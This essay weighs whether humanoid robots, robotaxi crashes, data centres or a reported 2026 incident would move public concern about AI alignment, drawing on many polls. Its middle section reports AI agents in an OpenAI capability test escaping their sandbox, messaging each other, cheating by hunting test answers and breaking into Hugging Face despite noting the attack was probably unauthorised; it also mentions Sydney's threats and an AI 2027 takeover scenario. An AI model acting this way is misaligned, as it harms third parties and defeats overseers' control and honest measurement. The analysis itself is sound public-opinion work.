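In the AAA Foundation's 2025 survey, 81 percent of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in fully automated cars, 72 percent about cost, 68 percent about hacking and 61 percent about privacy. Texans support the vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies, according to a poll reported by Ardary (2026). Most Americans in a 2021 survey worried that driverless cars would eliminate jobs, and many expected them to worsen inequality, according to an analysis reported by HealthDay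 (2026). In Britain, 73 percent of people are uneasy about driverless cars, according to YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. The greatest fear there is job losses, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026).

Surveys about driverless cars, like polls about robots, can't show how many people worry about AI pursuing unintended goals if their lists of concerns omit it. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports a survey in which 42 percent of Americans said they would refuse to use a robotaxi even if it were perfectly safe. Their reasons could include concern about jobs or privacy, dislike of the companies, or a deeper distrust of AI.

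One result does suggest a wider distrust. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found in March 2026 that people who didn't want AI to drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use for military analysis. But these could easily be people who already distrusted AI and applied that view to taxis. The AAA Foundation's trends point against a spreading fear of automated machines, because comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose while comfort with fully automated cars fell. People seem to have learned something about driverless cars in traffic that they did not apply even to driverless trains.

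The Cruise accident is the more telling case because it somewhat resembled an alignment problem. The manoeuvre was meant to make a crash scene safer, but in this case it made the scene more dangerous. The software had no plan of its own, and its mistake about the type of collision was a failure of perception. Still, the accident was about as clear an everyday example as one could find of a machine following the wrong objective. The public argument was mostly about whether Cruise had hidden the dragging from regulators.

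Eight days after California suspended Cruise's permits, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. Their joint declaration listed problems of control and alignment with human intent among the risks of AI. It attributed those risks mainly to highly capable general-purpose models and did not mention driverless cars.

Some public discussion of driverless cars did raise broader questions about AI. Both before and after the Tempe crash, journalists and philosophers debated whom a driverless car should save if it had to hit someone. The Moral Machine, an online experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas. This debate was about values in machines, but it assumed that engineers could make a car follow whatever values people chose, which alignment researchers doubt. In 2023 the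 engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety agency, drew lessons from driverless cars for AI in general in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Her lessons were mostly about reliability, such as how hard it is to predict the ways AI will fail. A full count of articles and hearings would no doubt find more examples, but only a very large number would change the overall conclusion.

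### Where the comparison with humanoids breaks down

Concern about a humanoid accident might spread further than concern about a robotaxi crash. Americans already know that cars kill tens of thousands of people a year, so another road death is familiar, and existing agencies can treat it as a traffic problem. An injury caused by a robot in a kitchen has no such familiar category or obvious agency to handle it. A robotaxi also does a single job and doesn't seem to want anything. A humanoid that chats with its owner through a language model would make the connection to AI much more obvious, and if its human shape led people to see intentions in it, they might ask what those intentions were.

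Other differences make humanoids a weaker trigger for public concern. A car weighs about two tonnes and can quickly kill a stranger, while Unitree's G1 humanoid weighs roughly as much as a child. Pedestrians can't avoid sharing the streets with robotaxis, but most people can decline to buy a household robot. Humanoids may therefore cause fewer deaths and affect fewer unwilling bystanders, at least until they are common in streets and workplaces.

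Timing also matters, because the Tempe crash happened more than four years before ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI system they could talk to. A similar death now might prompt broader questions. But people still treated the Cruise accident as a story about a car company, even though it happened ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and in the city where OpenAI has its headquarters.

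## What has moved public concern about AI so far

Public arguments about driverless cars have mostly been about roads and jobs. Another way to test the expectation about alignment is to find out when concern about AI rose and whether robots had anything to do with it.

### Whether people connect robots with AI

Alarm about robots can spread to AI only if people connect the two. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 29 percent named chatbots, while only 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Seven percent named images and videos.

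Pew put robots and science fiction in one category, so some of the 8 percent may have been thinking of a film rather than a real machine. People also associate AI with more than the first thing that comes to mind, and someone who answered "ChatGPT" might readily agree that a humanoid runs on AI too. Robots may also bring AI to mind more easily than AI brings robots to mind, since most adults in Britain and China told Hexagon that chatbots are robots. Even pollsters mix the two. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polls on AI are rare, and one of the few is a YouGov question about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

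Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee (2017), in *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, measured both fears on one scale. In a national survey, 1,541 American adults said how afraid they were of robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. About a quarter had heightened fear.

Combining the answers makes sense if people who fear robots also tend to fear AI, but that correlation wouldn't show that one fear leads to the other. Anxious people may fear both, and Liang and Lee found that people with high scores also tended to be more afraid of loneliness and unemployment.

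A combined score can also hide a change. Suppose a woman rates her fear from 1 to 4 and gives both robot questions a 3 and both AI questions a 1. If she gets used to robots but becomes afraid of AI, her ratings might swap, and her average would still be 2. To find out whether fear of robots spreads to AI, researchers would have to raise one group's fear of robots and then measure that group's fear of AI separately.

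### Concern about AI since 2021

Pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words to show a trend, and three organisations have done so. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026), and Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It surveyed 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and another 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two for 2025.

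| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | Concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 36% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | – |

Pew's figures show by far the largest change, a rise of 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and many well-known AI researchers and executives signed public warnings about AI in spring 2023. The timing doesn't separate the effect of chatbots from the effect of the warnings. Humanoid robots are a very unlikely cause, because few people outside laboratories had encountered one at the time.

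Pew's figures for concern have hardly changed since then. The two-point rise between June 2025 and June 2026 could easily be due to chance, because the later poll alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Yet the share of people who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI grew from 33 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in 2026. If hearing more about AI were enough to make people more concerned, concern should have kept rising too.

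Fear of extinction, by contrast, fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, while chatbots were becoming ordinary. It then partly recovered, rising six points between March and June 2025. That rise is only slightly larger than chance would explain, but the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively also rose, from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, according to YouGov.

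Much of the recent concern about AI is about jobs. Pew found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose most among adults under 30, from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes the same trend and connects it with jobs. Young people use AI more than older people do, so unfamiliarity hardly explains their concern.

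Using AI doesn't reliably make people less worried about human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. The heaviest users may have already been following the debate about AI. Still, if familiarity with chatbots can go along with more fear, familiarity with robots could too.

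### Belief, worry and priority

A person can think that AI will probably destroy humanity but not worry about it much, or worry about it but care more about paying the rent. Polls on AI risk often measure only belief, worry or priority, so readers have to assume the other two.

The share of people who believe AI threatens humanity depends heavily on the question. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53 percent of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. In a poll eight months later, only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Half of the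 believers probably did not change their minds in between. The gap may instead arise because voters differ from adults in general and because "destroy humanity" can mean something less final than extinction.

Worry is harder to interpret than belief. When YouGov asks how concerned people are about AI ending the human race, two people who both put the odds at one in a thousand may answer differently. One may say "not very" because extinction seems unlikely, and the other "very" because it would be terrible. Concern about AI also looks less striking beside other fears. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, while about 70 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would.

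The third measure, priority, matters most for salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks among the issues people care about. Only 6 percent of voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

Roughly 27 of every 100 voters thought extinction was likely, and 25 of those did not rank AI in their top two issues, so about 2 did (7 percent). The remaining 4 voters who ranked AI that highly must be among the other 73 (5 percent). Because the figures are rounded, these rates are too close to tell apart. Expecting extinction seems to make voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

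People may think extinction is a long way off, or that politicians can't prevent it. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The poll offers a little support for this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers have already encountered AI the most.

People can also support a policy without treating it as a priority. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Few people would turn down such a switch for anything dangerous, so the result doesn't show how high a priority it is for them. It does show that most voters already accepted the idea of keeping control over AI without a frightening robot to persuade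 them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month after that poll, AI systems acted against their developer's intentions on a large scale, and no robot was involved. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and several credentials its services use. The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". It found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets.

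Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said they were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI gave a fuller account in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies as agents, which worked through long tasks by themselves. The company had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, but it intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. The agents found ways around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages. Some then looked for the test answers on other companies' systems and broke into Hugging Face in the process.

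No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and almost all the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. OpenAI concludes that attempts to cheat on the tasks were a main cause of the break-in, and that training had previously rewarded similar cheating. One agent noted in its written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but would serve the goal.

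The agents sought a high score, but OpenAI wanted an honest measure of their abilities. A household robot that sweeps crumbs under the rug fails in the same way, with far less serious consequences. OpenAI says that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and that no human directed them, and it calls the incident a "warning shot". None of the public accidents with humanoids is nearly as clear an alignment failure.

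The incident was also nearly invisible. There was no video of a child doubled up in pain, and for several days even the agents' owner didn't know what they had done. Journalists had to convey the drama in words. Fatimah (2026) reported it for the German broadcaster DW in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, the day after OpenAI's announcement.

### Opinion before and after the break-in

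If a real case of misaligned AI can alarm the public without a robot, polls should have shifted after July 2026. In June, 27 percent of voters thought that AI would probably cause human extinction. In September, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). These two figures can't show a change, because a person can see a moderate risk of extinction without thinking it likely.

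The same problem affects the most quoted result from that autumn. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. That is far above the 43 percent who told YouGov in June 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. But the phrase "could potentially threaten" also covers dangers that respondents expect humanity to survive.

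In September, Quinnipiac repeated a question from its March 2026 poll about whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. 53 percent expected more harm, which the pollsters describe as "little changed". The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast seems just as steady. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds thought so in February, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports 64 percent in October, though different organisations ran the two polls.

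Fear of catastrophe appears to have risen. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain at about the same time. In the United States, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but stayed level among conservatives (45 and 44 percent), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If roughly a quarter of Americans are liberals, the increase among them alone would raise the national figure by about 5 points.

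Party politics can explain why only one side became more afraid, which the break-in can't easily do. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest, and the share was the same in August 2026, a month after the break-in. Over that period, Democrats' confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent, while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 percent. News of rogue AI agents is unlikely to have made Republicans more confident. A Republican president who took office in 2025 and favours rapid AI development might well have done so, and might also have made Democrats more suspicious.

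AI researchers also issued public warnings between July and the autumn polls. On 8 September, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly, according to SmarterArticles. Around the same time, a senior safety researcher publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, which made news around the world. Both the rise in British worry and the poll in The Express Tribune came just after these warnings. People may have been reacting to the researchers more than to the break-in, though the break-in may have made the researchers easier to believe.

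The kind of harm people fear is more relevant to alignment than how many are afraid. Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52 percent chose misuse by humans, and 33 percent chose autonomous agents, the danger closest to misalignment. The poll came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked another company without anyone telling them to, but there is no earlier figure to show whether the 33 percent had grown. Hardly any of that third can have learned this fear from living with a humanoid. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans in a mid-September poll also worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

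Many others may not believe such a thing is possible. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI*, a survey published in July 2026, found that 41.5 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, such as chatbots, "can only do what humans tell them to do". Someone who believes this and hears that AI agents broke into a company will naturally ask who gave the order. They might react the same way to a robot that hurt someone.

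Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, tried the story of the break-in on groups of liberal and conservative men and women in July and August. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) concludes that one sequence of arguments for AI safety rules worked with all of them. The sequence starts with current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to the break-in and finally to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and a message that people like during a session may not change what they think a month later. But the sequence fits the polls. The break-in seems to have persuaded people mainly by adding to problems they already knew about.

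The break-in did not produce anything like the jump of 2023, perhaps partly because large majorities already wanted off switches and slower development, which left little room for one. Pew last asked its question about concern and excitement in late June, less than three weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, so its next poll will be a much better test.

### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres, the warehouses full of computers where AI runs, are the most visible physical part of AI in the United States. The largest use as much electricity as a city. People there can find a data centre far more easily than a humanoid, and most will never see an AI agent break into a company.

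Until recently, few people paid much attention to data centres. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports that most of the 1,000 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 had heard little or nothing about new data centres in the country, and even fewer had heard about any planned near them. On 3 November 2026, data centres were the subject of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

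These results are the strongest evidence so far that a physical form can turn vague unease about AI into political action. Voters who would not have put AI among their top two issues still voted against a building. This fits well with Jain's argument that people act once they see the effects in their own lives.

But opponents of the data centres talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reports. None of these problems depends on what the computers are used for. A data centre that streamed films would make as much noise and draw on the same power lines, and an aligned AI system would need as much cooling as a misaligned one. As with robotaxis, people objected to the part of AI they encountered directly and asked for remedies specific to it, such as limits on construction.

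Some voters may have had larger worries, but alignment wasn't on any ballot, so we can't tell from the vote count how many feared losing control of AI. Others may have been punishing technology companies in general. Quinnipiac found in September that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The near-unanimous results also exaggerate opposition to data centres in the country as a whole. Measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents have already organised, and towns that welcome a data centre for its tax revenue have no reason to hold a vote. Opposition to a data centre also need not reflect concern about AI, since people have long opposed landfills, power lines and wind farms near their homes.

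Data centres are a useful comparison for humanoid robots because they are physical but don't appear to have minds. They are large and close to home, which was enough to provoke opposition but did not make alignment the subject of the debate. If humanoids are to turn public attention to alignment, it will have to be because they seem to have minds.

### Robot pictures and killer-robot films

People who have never met a humanoid robot have seen plenty of pictures of them, often in news about software. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* is about programs breaking into computers, but its lead image file is named "ai-agent-robot". Editors have a practical reason to choose such images, because readers learn nothing from a photograph of a server rack and a misaligned goal can't be photographed.

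A picture of a robot could change what readers think the danger is. A metal body suggests a physical attack that people could run away from or end by pulling a plug. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies and were working on many servers at once. Readers who have learned to picture rogue AI as a robot might conclude that there is no danger without robots. Others might take the story more seriously because of the picture. An experiment could test which reaction is more common by giving people the same article with different pictures and asking them afterwards what went wrong.

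The experiments closest to this are about fiction. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, surveyed Americans about fully autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have caused this, or people who oppose such weapons may be more likely to watch them. But Young and Carpenter also reminded some participants of well-known films before asking for their views, and the reminder strengthened opposition among keen science fiction fans.

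This is evidence that killer-robot films can affect political views, at least among fans. But the views were about weapons, which armies build to kill people. Someone could want to ban those weapons and still trust a household robot or a chatbot.

Science fiction can also make robots less disturbing. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people meet Telenoid, a pale robot with a human face and stumps for limbs. Beforehand, some read a short story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet and some read nothing. Those who had read the story found Telenoid the least eerie, perhaps because the story helped them make sense of it.

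Liang and Lee found that exposure to science fiction was one predictor of their combined score for fear of robots and AI. Together with the two experiments, this suggests that the effect of fiction depends on the story and on what researchers ask about afterwards. Pictures and films also seem to have a limited effect by themselves. *The Terminator* was nearly forty years old when Pew measured concern in 2021 and 2022, and only about 38 percent of Americans were then more concerned than excited about AI. That share rose to more than half within nine months of ChatGPT's release.

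## The argument that robots would make alignment a public concern, and the objections

The expectation that robots will make people worry about alignment grew out of an argument about software. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), Seth Herd agrees with a common warning among AI researchers that thinking of AI systems as human is risky, because most humans are harmless and an AI system may lack the instincts that make them so. But Herd thinks the comparison also has a benefit. People know from experience that a human can pursue a goal stubbornly, deceive others and behave unpredictably, and that capable humans can do more damage than incapable ones. Alignment researchers worry about much the same properties in AI, so someone who thinks of an AI system as a kind of person may find it easier to see why a very capable system could be dangerous.

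Herd expected AI assistants and companions to have this effect, especially once they could remember earlier conversations and so seemed to have a lasting identity. Mistakes by these assistants and companions would add to the effect, because they would resemble people but draw conclusions no person would. Herd held this view only weakly, since faster progress on such assistants could also bring dangerous AI closer.

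A reader replied that the backlash against AI would reach full swing "when robotics becomes sufficiently anthropomorphic", and asked people to imagine Sydney as a robot in their house. Sydney was the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in early 2023, when it threatened some users. The reader predicted a far stronger gut reaction than any number of research papers could produce.

In a second essay, in November 2025, Herd returned to software and imagined companies giving AI agents work slightly beyond what they can do reliably, because an agent that does half a job may still save money. In this scenario, some agents hack, steal or manipulate people as shortcuts to the goals their users set, but get caught because they are clumsy. News of their failures spreads online. Herd thinks this could alarm the public before anyone builds a system capable of taking over, and that public opinion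 could shift as quickly as it did on COVID-19 between February and March 2020.

Only the reader's reply, a few sentences long, is about robots, and Herd's reasoning applies to them only in part. A human shape suggests competence, and a robot that moves erratically is unpredictable. But a body doesn't show that a machine is deceptive, or that it knows people can switch it off. People would learn those things from what the robot said and did, which would depend mostly on the AI model controlling it. Sydney alarmed people through a browser window, without a body. The reader assumes that a body would make the same threats much more frightening.

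### Affection for robots

Another reader pointed out that some people had already fallen in love with chatbots, and that more human-like machines would attract more people. "Love is blind, as they say," the reader wrote. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from a new non-profit, the Physical AI Safety Institute, similarly argues that a body could make emotional attachment easier and appealing to more people. If so, owners may suspect their household robots less than any other machine.

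Herd replied that some people would love their AI and be blind to its faults, others would notice it doing strange and alarming things, and others would be alarmed by lost jobs. Herd admitted that the overall result was hard to predict, but expected more thought and evidence to bring the average person closer to seeing competent agents as dangerous.

There is some evidence that people can believe a machine has feelings and still not feel safe around it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience, meaning an inner life of some kind, would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, while 14 percent disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed.

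But those people were judging a type of machine, not a robot they had lived with for a year. Dog owners often adore their own dog and still want other people's dogs on leads. Robot owners might likewise trust their own robot and worry about everyone else's. There could still be public concern, but owners wouldn't be worried about the robot at home, which is the only one they could notice going wrong.

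Herd even sees people who sympathise with AI as possible allies. Campaigners for AI rights fear that humanity will build a new species and enslave it, and campaigners for AI safety fear that the new species will take over, so both groups could oppose building it. Once it exists, however, they have reason to disagree. A reliable off switch is one of the first things a safety campaigner would ask for, but someone who believes that a robot can suffer may object to switching it off, as some of the students did when Nao pleaded with them.

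### Clumsy robots

Robots might also reassure people by being bad at things. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has said that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is", according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks*. A humanoid that can't open a door is less capable than it looks, and people who watch it struggle may conclude that warnings about powerful AI are silly. Herd accepts that incompetent agents give people an excuse to believe AI will never be capable of much, and treats as an open question why incompetence would alarm people instead.

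In an experiment reported in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants but stayed motionless with others.

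Pepper's errors reduced people's trust in it and its influence on their decisions in both conditions. When the expressive Pepper made errors, participants' oxytocin levels rose. Oxytocin has a reputation for helping people bond, but participants with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the hormone reflected suspicion, not affection.

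So a bungling robot isn't necessarily endearing. But people can distrust a robot's advice because they think it is stupid, without thinking it is dangerous, and Herd's argument depends on their thinking it is dangerous. The researchers also measured only brain activity, oxytocin, trust and influence, not opinions about AI in general.

Robots may not stay clumsy for long either. Barez notes that the best humanoid half-marathon time fell from over two and a half hours in 2025 to about 50 minutes in 2026, although the winning robot had a pre-mapped track, its own lane and a support crew behind it. Manufacturers will also have to fix the obvious failures before they can sell many robots. Published success rates for the AI models that control robots are typically around 80 to 90 percent in controlled tests, and the Physical AI Safety Institute expects households to reject machines that fail so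 often. The institute worries more about robots that do very well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in the real world.

This makes Herd's argument harder to apply to robots. A company can release a half-working software agent to millions of people overnight, but most families would get a household robot only after its maker had fixed its most visible mistakes.

The number of robots partly makes up for this. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that gets 99 percent of its movements right would still make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. A robot a hundred times more reliable would make one mistake a day. They cite a projection that around 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, and at that rate those robots would make around 82,000 mistakes a day in total. Nearly all would be minor, such as dropping a sock, but someone would probably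 film the more serious ones.

### Fears about jobs and injuries

Alarm about robots may never become alarm about alignment. Four days after a G1 kicked a boy in Ürümqi, Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, called for keeping robots away from children until they are safe. The same precaution would make sense for any dangerous machine, such as a lawnmower. However, the article's summary line, "So much for Asimov's rules", referred to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, the first of which forbids robots to harm humans. Those laws are about what a robot should and shouldn't be willing to do, so popular culture already has a way of talking about something close to alignment.

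In *They're coming for our bodies*, the journalist Shah (2026) is alarmed by the AI companies and their owners rather than by the robots themselves. Shah describes humanoids as the AI industry's next step after dominating the online world, and notes that Tesla has replaced car assembly lines in California with lines for its Optimus robot. Shah also expects the project to fail, which someone worried about very capable machines would be unlikely to predict.

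Herd replies that an AI system that could learn any job would be close to the original meaning of artificial general intelligence, so a law against such systems would slow the development of dangerous AI even if the people who voted for it cared only about their wages. That may be true of some laws, but not of one that only kept humanoids out of warehouses, since it wouldn't affect the agents in data centres. The reply also replaces the claim that people would come to worry about alignment with the hope that they would support useful policies for other reasons.

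A more direct reply is that robotics researchers have started to talk about alignment themselves. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, reports on a group of researchers who argue that work on aligning AI with human values has focused almost entirely on chatbots and must go much further for robots. If experts like these explain the next robot accident on television, viewers may at least hear about alignment.

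### Danger without a body

Robots could also lead people to think that AI needs a body to be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, lists the fear of robots as a myth in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It says that a misaligned superhuman system "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Such a system could outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders, or pay people to do physical work without their knowing its purpose.

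The institute lists the robot myth with two others, that the danger comes from machines becoming conscious and that it comes from machines becoming evil. Sydney in a robot's body would encourage all three mistakes, because it would be a robot that seemed conscious and malicious. A person who learned about AI risk from that machine might feel safe with a polite program that was pursuing the wrong goal.

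Several groups argued in 2026 that robot bodies do matter. The Physical AI Safety Institute says that an AI system that aims to cause physical harm today usually has to persuade a person to act for it. It cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport with instructions to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. The truck didn't arrive, and he went home. The system would not have needed to persuade a robot under its control. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, adds that the most dangerous physical actions currently require several people to cooperate.

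Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for robot safety, also worry that robots could be hard to stop after something goes wrong. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own servers, but switching off a fleet of robots might mean going to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Permanent network connections would make that easier, but they would also give hackers a way in. A robot with capable hands might also be able to remove its own safety hardware.

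These are good reasons for alignment researchers to study robots, though two of the groups are looking for supporters or collaborators for that work. They are less effective as an answer to the objection, because they mostly concern robots that nobody can build yet. The Physical AI Safety Institute says that today's leading AI systems could certainly get a person to do a physical task more easily than they could control a robot to do it. People who learned to fear such robots would still have to learn that the same system can be dangerous without a body.

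### Software may become dangerous first

Robots may arrive too late. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind whom Rachman and colleagues quote, expects robots in people's daily lives in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. Two years earlier, Tan would have said "maybe 10 years", so the estimate has shortened.

Some forecasts for software are even shorter. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI system by March 2027 that writes software better than the best human programmers, and keeps it in-house. An update in July 2025 pushed the forecast about a year and a half later, but such a system would probably still arrive before the robots.

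In one ending of AI 2027, mass production of robots starts only after the American government has deployed a superintelligent system throughout the military and begun using it to industrialise. The system is misaligned, and by then it has too much influence for anyone to shut it down easily. If events happened in that order, household robots would be a result of losing control and would arrive too late to serve as a warning.

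Herd takes a version of this objection seriously. The public might laugh at clumsy assistants while a laboratory privately finishes something far more capable, and the alarm would then come too late to influence much. Herd replies that a slower route to dangerous AI would give people longer to live with weaker agents, and that even late alarm might make the people in charge a little more cautious. This reply applies better to software than to robots, because millions of people already use AI agents, and the break-in at Hugging Face made the news when most families had never been in a room with a humanoid.

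### Alarm without new policy

In *AI 2027*, the public has turned strongly against AI by August 2027, but its opposition makes little difference. Officials fear losing to China. Few people outside the government and the company building the strongest systems know what they can do, and voters can't easily demand limits on a system they haven't heard of.

Governments can also respond only to the loudest complaints. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, which is very critical of the Trump administration, argues that this happened in the United States. By March 2026 the president had accepted some regulation on the issues that angered people most, such as children's safety and electricity bills near data centres, but the administration still wanted rapid AI development and to override state regulation.

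Fear doesn't automatically make people want stricter laws either. In both the smaller experiment by Pauketat and colleagues and their largest, which had 1,451 American adults, autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful but did not increase support for bans. The larger sample makes it less likely that they missed an effect. People who thought AI was more harmful did tend to support bans more (a correlation of 0.58), so long-held fears may affect policy views even though reading a paragraph about a fictional assistant did not.

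One answer to this objection is that a frightening robot could make people who already want regulation care enough to vote on it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 66 percent of the public wanted governments to immediately regulate AI with subjective experience, though only 31 percent wanted a ban.

Opposition to data centres shows that determined voters can win when a project needs local permission. Training an AI model or buying a robot needs no such permission, so voters would have to work through national politicians, who have other priorities. Herd hopes public alarm will bring more money for alignment research, delay AI development somewhat, and make it socially harder for developers to dismiss the danger, but doesn't expect it to shut development down.

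### Bostrom's forecast, twelve years on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought about robot accidents well before the current humanoids were built. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits his 2014 book, more than any other, with moving worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". This counts slightly against the reader who thought a robot would raise more concern about alignment than all the papers, although the book mainly persuaded people who were willing to read several hundred pages.

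*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a reprinted excerpt, describes a scenario in which AI gradually comes to operate trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Accidents happen occasionally, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic, and investigators blame the AI's judgement. Some people call for tighter regulation and others for better engineering, while the industry carries on. As the machines improve, accidents become rarer, and people draw what seems a well-supported conclusion: "The smarter the AI, the safer it is."

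| Bostrom's scenario (2014) | Events by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems make fatal or serious errors | Driverless cars did so in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023 |
| People debate regulation and better engineering | Hearings, recalls, suspended permits and some new state laws followed |
| Development continues | Waymo provides nearly half a million paid rides a week |
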